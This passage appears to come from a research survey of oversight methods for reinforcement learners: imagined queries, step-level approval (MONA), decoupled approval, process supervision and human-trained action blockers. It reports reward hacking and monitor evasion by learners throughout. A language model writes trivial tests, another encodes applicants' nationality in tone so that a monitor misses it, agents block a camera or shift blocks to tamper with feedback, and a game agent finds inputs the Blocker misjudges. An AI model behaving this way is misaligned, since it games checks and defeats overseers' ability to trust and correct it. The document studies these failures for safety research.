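| Clip | J | log p | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car passes through a barrier | 10 | −20 | **10** | 4 | −10 |
| A broken-down lorry blocks the ramp | 9 | −8 | 9 | **6.6** | 1 |
| Ordinary traffic | 6 | −2 | 6 | 5.4 | **4** |

When λ is too small, the person has to judge events that cannot happen and may not be able to tell what the clip shows. Raising λ too far keeps the queries close to ordinary conditions, so they leave out rare situations that the learner may meet.

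The best value of λ depended on the task. In a simple car-racing game with image input, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by allowing only trajectories that the world model predicted. Even with a high λ, the clips from this game were incomprehensible until they also started each one from a real recorded state. In the navigation task, λ had to be low because the learner began far from the trap and no realistic short trajectory reached it.

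### Tests with simulated users

A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels in these experiments. For the comparison methods, the same program labelled real trajectories from the training environment, generated either by a policy that maximised the current reward model or by random actions.

In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of unsafe states, and its learner never entered the trap. The comparison methods recognised none, and their learners had a failure rate of 75%. However, the task was set up to favour imagined queries. The learner started training in the corner opposite the trap and almost never met it, but started the test beside it. Each query was a single step with λ = 0 and used hand-written rules of motion, so the program could ask about any point on the map. The result shows the value of asking about places the learner has not visited,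 but it does not test whether a *learned* world model can depict them.

ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods when Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation learners from the same starting point as in training. The same was true in a digit-recognition task. Imagined queries help most when the system will face situations that its training environment rarely produces.

The racing game is better evidence for the whole method because in that game the program learned its world model from recordings. ReQueST beat both comparison methods even though training and test conditions were identical. Removing the lowest-reward queries reduced performance most, because the car seldom left the road in the other data.

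### Contractors in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used contractors to test whether real people could supply what ReQueST needs, which had been an open question. Their learner sees a small arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the learner steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the learner can fall off the edge.

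People supplied the data for both models. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere without falling off. One contractor then spent 10 hours drawing *reward sketches*, which are curves along the timeline of an imagined clip that show how well the learner is doing at each moment. The first round used 500 clips generated from random actions, and the second used the 200 clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward. Performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, so most of the human effort went into teaching the program how the world works.

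The resulting learner ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner with access to the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times in training even in the best case. In total, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in the real arena, depending on the arena's size. All of its unsafe events during training were falls by the contractors while they explored. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent these falls, and expected that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. That is plausible in a game, but exploration in a dangerous real task would put the people or their equipment at risk.

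In a second version of the arena, the distance between two movable blocks communicated the reward. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and hardly did the task. ReQueST's learner could still collect apples, because its reward came from the sketches of people who had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

The method still used some hand-written rewards. The contractor sketched higher values as the learner approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. To make the learner eat the apple, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The learner exploited this bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, and looking back so that it could collect the bonus again.

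Highest-reward queries are meant to catch this sort of exploit. But the search for those queries maximised the reward model's output without the bonus, while the learner's reward would include it. Such queries can reveal reward hacking in advance only if the search for them uses every part of the final reward.

### Dangers the world model leaves out

ReQueST depends on a world model that can depict the dangers that matter. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by discarding every recording that contained an unsafe event, retraining the world model and collecting new sketches. The learner was about as safe as before. The remaining recordings still showed the edge, though no falls, and the contractor gave a low score to any clip in which the agent came too close to it.

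Asking people to judge imagined behaviour works only if there is some visible warning of danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the gripper opens. A world model trained only on successful carrying might show the cup staying in the air. They suggest recording plastic cups being dropped, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain.

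Their world model rendered even familiar objects unreliably. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model generated them in arbitrary places, so the experimenters chose starting positions that kept the blocks in sight. The contractor had instructions to sketch a reward of zero when a clip was too blurred to follow. That is a reasonable rule for an annotator, but it means that a danger the model renders as a blur is scored as neutral.

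In principle, a person could also watch the finished learner act in the world model and decide whether to deploy it. Rahtz and colleagues' world model was not accurate enough for this. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the learner did in the real arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application.

A more accurate model would reduce these problems but probably not remove them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

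J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

so that planning in the model would favour the worse policy. The paper proves that for large sets of policies, such as all policies that choose actions with some randomness, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. The theorem says nothing about how large the resulting mistakes are. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of the problem cannot occur, which favours short plans.

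People's judgements can make a world model's errors worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze whose world model lets the learner pass through a wall. Someone asked to choose the better clip may pick the one that reaches the goal sooner, and so reward the impossible shortcut. *RENEW* instead asks which clip is more *realistic* and uses the answers to repair the world model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with its log-likelihood under the world model, so that training makes the realistic transitions more probable.

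Using 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%. The comparisons targeted transitions where the world model's predictions were least certain. Learning a world model from scratch with comparisons alone took about a million of them to match the accuracy from 1,000 recorded transitions. A program that knew the true dynamics made all the comparisons, so it is unclear how well people would do.

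### Human feedback on newer world models

Little work from 2025 and 2026 trains a reward on people's judgements of imagined behaviour, and the closest successor to ReQueST still uses a small world model of a racing game. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, DROPJ, with ReQueST using human labels. ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step query, so the person waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best result. In DROPJ, the person drives the imagined car for five minutes, deliberately including some bad driving, and the program cuts the recordings into pairs of clips for comparison.

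The person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the reward model is trained towards a 100% probability that the person prefers it. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model meets a 75% target when the clips' total rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1, whereas a 100% target keeps increasing the difference, so safety outweighs speed. Cars trained with these answers spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but covered somewhat less distance.

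DROPJ omits the query that finds reward hacking. It collects all its clips before a reward model exists, so none of them can show what the model will overrate. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST's search afterwards, which would restore the check but require some waiting.

In their experiment, two people were given the same 600 queries, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because the world model had produced things that made no sense. When both answered a query that involved an unsafe clip, they disagreed only 2% of the time. The system was trained entirely in the world model, but the recordings used to build that model included deliberate mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider such examples necessary and propose staging them gently, for instance by letting a vehicle roll into foam barriers.

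With large video models, people mostly judge imagined behaviour to *evaluate* a finished policy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and names only two systems in which people judge generated rollouts. In one of them, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's robotics team, 2025), a video model generates what a two-armed robot's cameras would see, and people mark each eight-second clip as a success or a failure. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the clips underestimated success rates but ranked the policies accurately. The team also generated scenes containing hazards, such as a knife or a hot object, looked for unsafe behaviour and then reproduced examples of it with a real robot. Rahtz and colleagues' world model was too inaccurate to support this check, though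 none of the judgements of Veo's clips went back into a reward.

When a system trains on imagined behaviour, a person may not judge it first. In *VLAW* (2026), a learned reward model selects the successful clips that a robot policy learns from.

A person's verdict on an imagined clip is useful only if the real attempt would have ended the same way, a property that Wan and colleagues call *outcome preservation*. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), one annotator applied the same criteria to 600 real robot attempts and their imagined counterparts. The success rates differed by 12 percentage points on average, and by 26 for one policy at peeling cucumbers. The imagined rate was usually lower than the real one. Overestimating success is more dangerous, and *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that an existing world model often showed a robot completing a task after a grasp that had failed. More careful annotators would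 not have helped, because the clips showed successes that never happened. Better training cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

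## Rewarding approval of each step instead of the final outcome

Human comparisons and judgements of imagined clips both aim to improve the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adds up that reward over a whole trajectory, so a learner may take actions that score low now if they lead to high scores later. Over a long task, it can find sequences of actions that earn high reward for reasons nobody foresaw. In another form of supervision, an overseer judges each action by where it seems likely to lead, and training gives the action no credit for the rewards that actually follow.

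### How outcome rewards teach long strategies

When a trajectory ends with a high reward, training raises the probability of the earlier actions that led to it. This process teaches a chess program to sacrifice a piece, and it also leads learners to elaborate exploits of a faulty reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of reward hacking in *MONA*. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward immediately. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the high return depends on at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a car that brakes on the on-ramp loses speed at first, and braking raises the return only if the car stays there while the motorway traffic speeds up.

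Multi-step hacks are harder for people to catch, partly because early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and partly because the hacks can look like skill. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. It turned out to be brilliant, and the objective was not in doubt because the rules of Go define winning exactly. If the reward might be wrong, a person watching an equally baffling move could not tell whether the learner had found a better strategy or a fault in the reward.

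Scoring each step is not enough if the algorithm still sums the scores, because the learner can then accept a poor score on one step to get better scores later.

### The MONA objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At time t, the two methods choose an action to maximise different quantities:

ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
MONA: rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ)

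Here rₜ is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval of action aₜ in state sₜ, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because rewards from later steps don't count towards this one, as if γ were zero. The overseer's approval is still non-myopic, since the overseer may predict the action's consequences but may not wait to see them. In practice, a single score can cover both rₜ and A.

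Consider a two-step version of the on-ramp, with invented numbers and no discounting. The immediate reward is the mean speed of traffic, and the overseer sees nothing wrong with either action:

| First action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Ordinary return | Approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake on the ramp | 10 | 20 | **30** | 5 | 15 |
| Start to merge | 12 | 13 | 25 | 5 | **17** |

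Ordinary reinforcement learning favours braking because of the 20 points that follow. MONA gives braking no credit for those points, so it favours merging even though the overseer has not noticed the exploit. An overseer who foresaw the queue would approve of braking less, which would increase merging's lead. But MONA does not protect against overseers who approve bad steps by mistake. If the overseer mistook braking for caution and gave it 8, braking would score 18, higher than merging.

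RLHF for chatbots already resembles MONA when people rate single replies and later turns do not affect the reward. MONA makes more of a difference for systems trained on the outcome of long tasks.

To apply MONA to a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward and run an ordinary training algorithm. They analyze the result with *causal influence diagrams*, which *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used to compare designs for safe AI. Arrows in a diagram run from each action to whatever it affects. A learner has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, whereas in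 MONA they stop at the current step. One path in MONA still passes through the approval, so the learner can gain by making a bad action look good.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that good approval can make up for the short horizon. Suppose the approval of an action equals the return an expert policy would earn after it. With perfect optimisation, MONA then earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, and if the expert is optimal, so is MONA.

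MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but there is no proof that it rules them out. A learner may take the first step of one by accident if that step scores well on its own. A language model may also plan ahead for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as a character its developers have given it.

### Three tests

Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In both, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same reward for each step. They differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the second step's reward to train the first step.

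In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests of its code. The experimenters had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

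In the loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any hint of nationality. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest average reward possible without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's model earned roughly that. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more, while its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's reward fell sharply, while that of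 MONA's model hardly changed.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid world in which the learner should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. A learner that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. Approval was calculated from how well a policy with the intended behaviour would do from each state. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data for neural-network learners, ordinary reinforcement learning ended up hacking the reward in 91.5% of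 cases and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also retrained a policy that initially blocked the camera every time.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in this grid world, meaning the number of steps of later reward that counted towards each action. Longer horizons made hacking more common. Without approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when they added a lot of noise to the approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

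The results agree across three different tasks, but the experimenters designed all three to provoke multi-step hacking, and the language tasks are only two steps long. Experiments in another environment, an auction between several agents, were inconclusive. None of the approvals came from people, so the tests measure the effect of withholding later reward during training, not how well people can judge individual steps.

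### When approval depends on outcomes

Using outcomes to improve approval can bring the hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision and used the result as the approval. The learner again encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone even though it had not been trained to.

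Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out. Estimating how useful the action will be to the *learner* is less restrictive, and they expect it to be the right choice in many cases. Delegating the estimate to a better forecaster is riskier. In a prediction market on the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so raise the approval of a biased summary. The method that depends most on outcomes is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer plays out the whole trajectory and approves according to the final reward.

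Heath began to test this range by replacing the calculated approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between these estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the learner never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the learner may not have trained long enough to hack the reward. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise hacking.

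### Decoupled approval

MONA leaves the learner an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. If it can alter the channel that carries the approval, such as a file or a sensor, it can do this without persuading anyone. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy just over four years before MONA. Each training step goes as follows:

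1. The policy draws two actions independently from the same probabilities, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
2. The learner carries out a.
3. The overseer gives a score for k in the original state, and the learner receives that score, possibly altered by the effects of a.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the score. The score has no bearing on a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office assistant can either do its work, which the overseer scores at 5, or press a button, which the overseer scores at 1. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the assistant receives. If the overseer scores the action taken, work earns 5 and pressing the button earns 11, so the assistant learns to press the button. Now suppose the overseer instead scores an action chosen independently of the one taken, and the assistant presses the button half the time. The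 button then adds 5 on average to the score of either action. Work averages 10 and pressing the button averages 6, a difference of 4, the same as if the button did nothing.

In the general case, the training update is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

where δ is the true approval, c is the amount added by tampering, and the last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. That direction averages to zero over all the actions the policy might ask about, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Since c depends on the action taken and not on k, its contribution also averages to zero.

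The experiments used a 3D apple-collecting world like that of Rahtz and colleagues, where two movable blocks again transmitted the feedback. A network trained on the true reward supplied the approvals.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
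| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic approval accounted for most of the improvement. Learners trained on it no longer sought out the blocks but still moved any they came across. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of a learner that had nothing to gain from tampering. In a second pair of learners, based on a different algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the learner evaded it by shifting each block a little at a time. Each figure averages only two training runs, though the runs differed little except under ordinary reinforcement learning.

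The guarantee assumes that tampering raises all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because an action might raise the score only for queries about that same action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer must judge an action whose effects never appear.

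### Step-level feedback in mathematics

The largest comparisons of step-level and outcome-level feedback from people come from mathematics, where researchers call them *process supervision* and *outcome supervision*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school problems. They counted wrong answers and also checked how often a *correct* answer rested on faulty reasoning:

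| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for correct final answers; outcome-trained reward model picks the solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated people's worked solutions; step-trained reward model picks the solution | 14.1% | 3.5% |

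Outcome supervision was therefore almost as good at producing correct answers, and it needed only a few tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. However, it was worse at producing sound reasoning. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning percentages are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

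A reward model trained only on final answers matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. The experimenters warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their satisfaction ratings.

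*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. Its reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution, so ten steps at 95% each scored about 60%. The highest-scoring of many attempts was correct for 78.2% of a set of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained one.

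The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model to supply the labels. The small models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, probably because a step label shows where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. Showing labellers the wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highest made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. They did not use the reward models to train the problem-solving model, so their results show that step labels help to *select* good solutions, but not whether they prevent reward hacking.

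### What replaced human step labels

Training on mathematics and code now often uses *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the tests without judging the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that models trained to judge steps bring back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that these checks had removed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that such models usually failed on problems harder than those in the two standard benchmarks and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

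Developers who still use step labels increasingly get them from machines. One common method samples several continuations from a step and counts how many reach the correct answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 75%. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, labels the steps after seeing the correct answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a judge that reads ordinary language.

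These replacements save labour, but some make approval depend on outcomes, which MONA must avoid. Scoring a step by its sampled continuations does this, much like the frozen model in the loan task. That may do little harm in mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong. It is more worrying for agents that act in the world, because it is seldom clear whether a single action is correct, and developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Labels from a proof checker avoid the problem, but only where a formal proof can settle whether a step is valid.

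### What step-by-step approval costs

A learner trained with MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. It would probably never learn AlphaGo's Move 37, because the overseer would have rated it a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in order to avoid harmful strategies that are equally hard to understand. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought had limited consequences, and recommended better monitoring first. For some tasks, the loss is large even when no superhuman insight is involved. For example, a chip's power consumption is easy to measure, but judging each decision in its layout takes detailed expert knowledge.

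Approving each step also requires many more judgements. A person can compare two 300-step traffic recordings with one answer, but approving every action in them would take 600. The decoupled approval experiments used about 100 million steps per learner, which was possible only because a network supplied the approvals. A reward model trained on a sample of human approvals can replace the overseer on the remaining steps, though it can make mistakes. AI assistance may also help people judge each step.

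Larger steps reduce the work but leave more room for hacking within a step. In the programming task, writing all the code counts as one step, so a model could still cheat by listing the expected test outputs instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately, which may be very small for a highly capable system.

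## Blocking actions during training and automating the blocker

Step-by-step approval lowers the score of a bad action but does not stop the learner from taking it. This is harmless in most simulators, but on a real road somebody has to block the action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues built such a veto into training and called the method *human-intervention reinforcement learning* (HIRL). They also trained a classifier to take over from the person, since a learner may need 100 million steps of practice, too many for anyone to watch.

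### How a person blocks an action

In HIRL, every action passes through the person before it reaches the environment. Each step goes as follows:

1. The learner observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The person looks at both and decides whether the action would be catastrophic.
3. If it would not, the action goes ahead and the learner receives the usual reward.
4. If it would, the person sends a safe action a* to the environment instead. The learner receives a penalty r* in place of the reward for a*.
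5. The program records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

The penalty is meant to change what the learner proposes. Without it, a car that proposed driving into a pedestrian would receive the reward for the safe action that replaced its proposal, and nothing would train it to stop proposing the dangerous one.

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly but must not hit anyone. The overseer's decisions determine which actions are catastrophic, so nobody has to define them in advance. The replacement action only has to avert the catastrophe, whereas a person who takes over a robot's controls usually also demonstrates a better way to do the task. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders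 drew the more general lesson from the method that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

Blocking is most useful against what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which the learner can still escape at the last moment. In Pong, for example, a player can move the paddle away from the edge of the screen just before touching it. Losing a point is harder to block because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looked wrong. The method also suits the blocked on-ramp poorly, since no single act of braking looks catastrophic.

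### Training the Blocker

The recorded decisions are labelled examples, so a classifier can learn from them which actions the person would have blocked. Saunders and colleagues called this classifier the *Blocker* and built it as an image-recognition network that received the game screen and the proposed action. They tested it on decisions kept out of its training data. Once it predicted those well, the Blocker took over from the person, replacing catastrophic actions and imposing the penalties for the rest of the learner's training.

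A Blocker can stop a harmless action or let a catastrophic one through, and the second error is far worse. The network outputs a probability, so the experimenters could set the threshold at which the Blocker stopped an action. They started with a very low threshold, which blocked many harmless actions, and raised it until the learner had enough freedom to learn the game.

Even a low miss rate matters over a long run. In Pong, the learner kept proposing about one catastrophic action every 100,000 frames. Over 100 million frames that is 1,000 attempts, so a Blocker that missed one in a thousand would let through about one catastrophe.

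Like a reward model trained only on early clips, the Blocker has no examples of the new situations the learner reaches as it improves. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight when this happens, although their experiments used only one period.

### Results in three Atari games

Two of the experimenters acted as overseers. In each game, a new learner played for about 4.5 hours while a person watched every frame. The experimenters then paused the game to train the Blocker, and the learner played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker overseeing it.

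Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the experimenters chose outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle must stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on Level 1. These catastrophes are all locally avoidable, meaning they can be prevented by changing only the actions just before them, so the overseers had to recognise danger but did not need to be good at the games.

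Learners without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners trained with HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still became good at both. In Road Runner, HIRL cut deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but a learner dying at the lower rate would still die about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, which it might have done because it changes how the game responds to the learner's choices. Learners with a Blocker improved faster and scored higher than learners that received the same penalties without blocking.

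A Blocker trained on one learner can also supervise another, so the person does not have to start again whenever developers change the algorithm. The experimenters tested this in Pong with several other learners, including one previously trained on a modified game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. That learner had a strong tendency to go there. The Blocker stopped every learner's every attempt to enter the zone, and all of them still mastered the game.

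The Blocker had perfect records in Pong and Space Invaders, where the experimenters had chosen catastrophes because they were simple to learn. In Pong, the Blocker only has to recognise the position of the paddle. The bird in Road Runner can die in many more ways, which makes its catastrophes harder to learn.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

Road Runner also differs from the other two games because the learner can gain points through the catastrophe. The bird scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. If it dies at a precise moment, it repeats part of Level 1 and earns more there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement learners discover this exploit and use it repeatedly.

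This is a form of reward hacking that particularly affects weak learners and would not trap a human player. Saunders and colleagues describe it as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the behaviour lower the score, although some very different behaviour would raise it.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker still prevented the usual version of the trick, but the bird looks different at the top of the screen than it does elsewhere, which is presumably why the Blocker classified the situation as safe.

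Saunders and colleagues compare the learner to a random search for inputs that the Blocker misjudges. The learner can find these inputs without any information about the Blocker. It tries many actions at random, and when the Blocker misses a death that earns reward, training makes that death more likely. The frozen reward models tested by Ibarz and colleagues failed in much the same way. In Pong, the game's score offers no reward for entering the forbidden zone, so training would not have reinforced an error by the Blocker there. One learner was trained to seek out the zone, but the Blocker still passed that test because the danger always looks the same.

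The experimenters then found labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. Average deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, so a small amount of careless labelling had caused most of the failure. But the experimenters looked for the mistakes only after the learner had died many thousands of times, and a correction made that late would not help where the first death matters.

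### Why a penalty without blocking never reached zero

A large enough penalty might seem to make blocking unnecessary. The learner would cause a few catastrophes, receive the penalty and then avoid them. Saunders and colleagues tested this with learners that a person had blocked at the start, but that afterwards only received a penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in a whole game, so no catastrophe was ever worth it. (The algorithm used for Space Invaders limits every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a penalty there.)

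These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. There are two likely explanations. The learner picks its actions partly at random, so it may occasionally pick a terrible one by chance. It may also forget what it learned, because training on new experience changes the network weights that stored it. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of knowledge.

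To separate the effects of randomness and forgetting, the experimenters counted the catastrophes *attempted* by the Pong learner that had a Blocker. In some runs they made it always choose the action its policy gave the highest probability, which removes the randomness. In some they switched learning off, which prevents forgetting.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per game |
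|---|---|---|
| Partly random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Partly random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Forgetting explains most of the attempts, and chance explains a small share. Removing the randomness while leaving learning on raised the attempts more than sixfold. Switching learning off cut them by three quarters, even when the learner still acted partly at random.

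After the learner had mastered Pong, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. A learner that avoids a danger stops receiving penalties for it, and after enough uneventful games it forgets to avoid the danger. It then has to cause the catastrophe again to relearn. In the interview, Saunders calls this the "Sisyphean curse" of reinforcement learning, and gives the example of a car that would have to run people over every so often for as long as it trained.

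A Blocker does not forget in this way, because it is a separate network that the learner's training does not change. It has to stay in place while the learner trains. Saunders expected that the learner would eventually stop proposing blocked actions and be safe to deploy. The bottom row of the table gives some support for this, but only in Pong, with learning switched off and no randomness.

A different remedy is to stop relying on reward. In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) trained the policy directly to predict which action the person preferred, so that it would not keep trying dangerous actions in search of a higher return. They tested the idea only in grid worlds, with a program in place of the person.

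### The cost of a person's attention

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time that a person must spend before the Blocker can take over:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows a catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

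0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The cost was this low because the new learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the person started with a learner that was already this careful, the calculation would have been

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

without a break, or about 67 working weeks of 40 hours. The better behaved the learner is at the start, the longer the person has to wait for examples of what to block. A safer learner still needs a Blocker, because it may not stay safe in a new environment.

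Faster judgements help only a little. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human needs at least about 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed someone would have to watch the careful learner continuously for two weeks.

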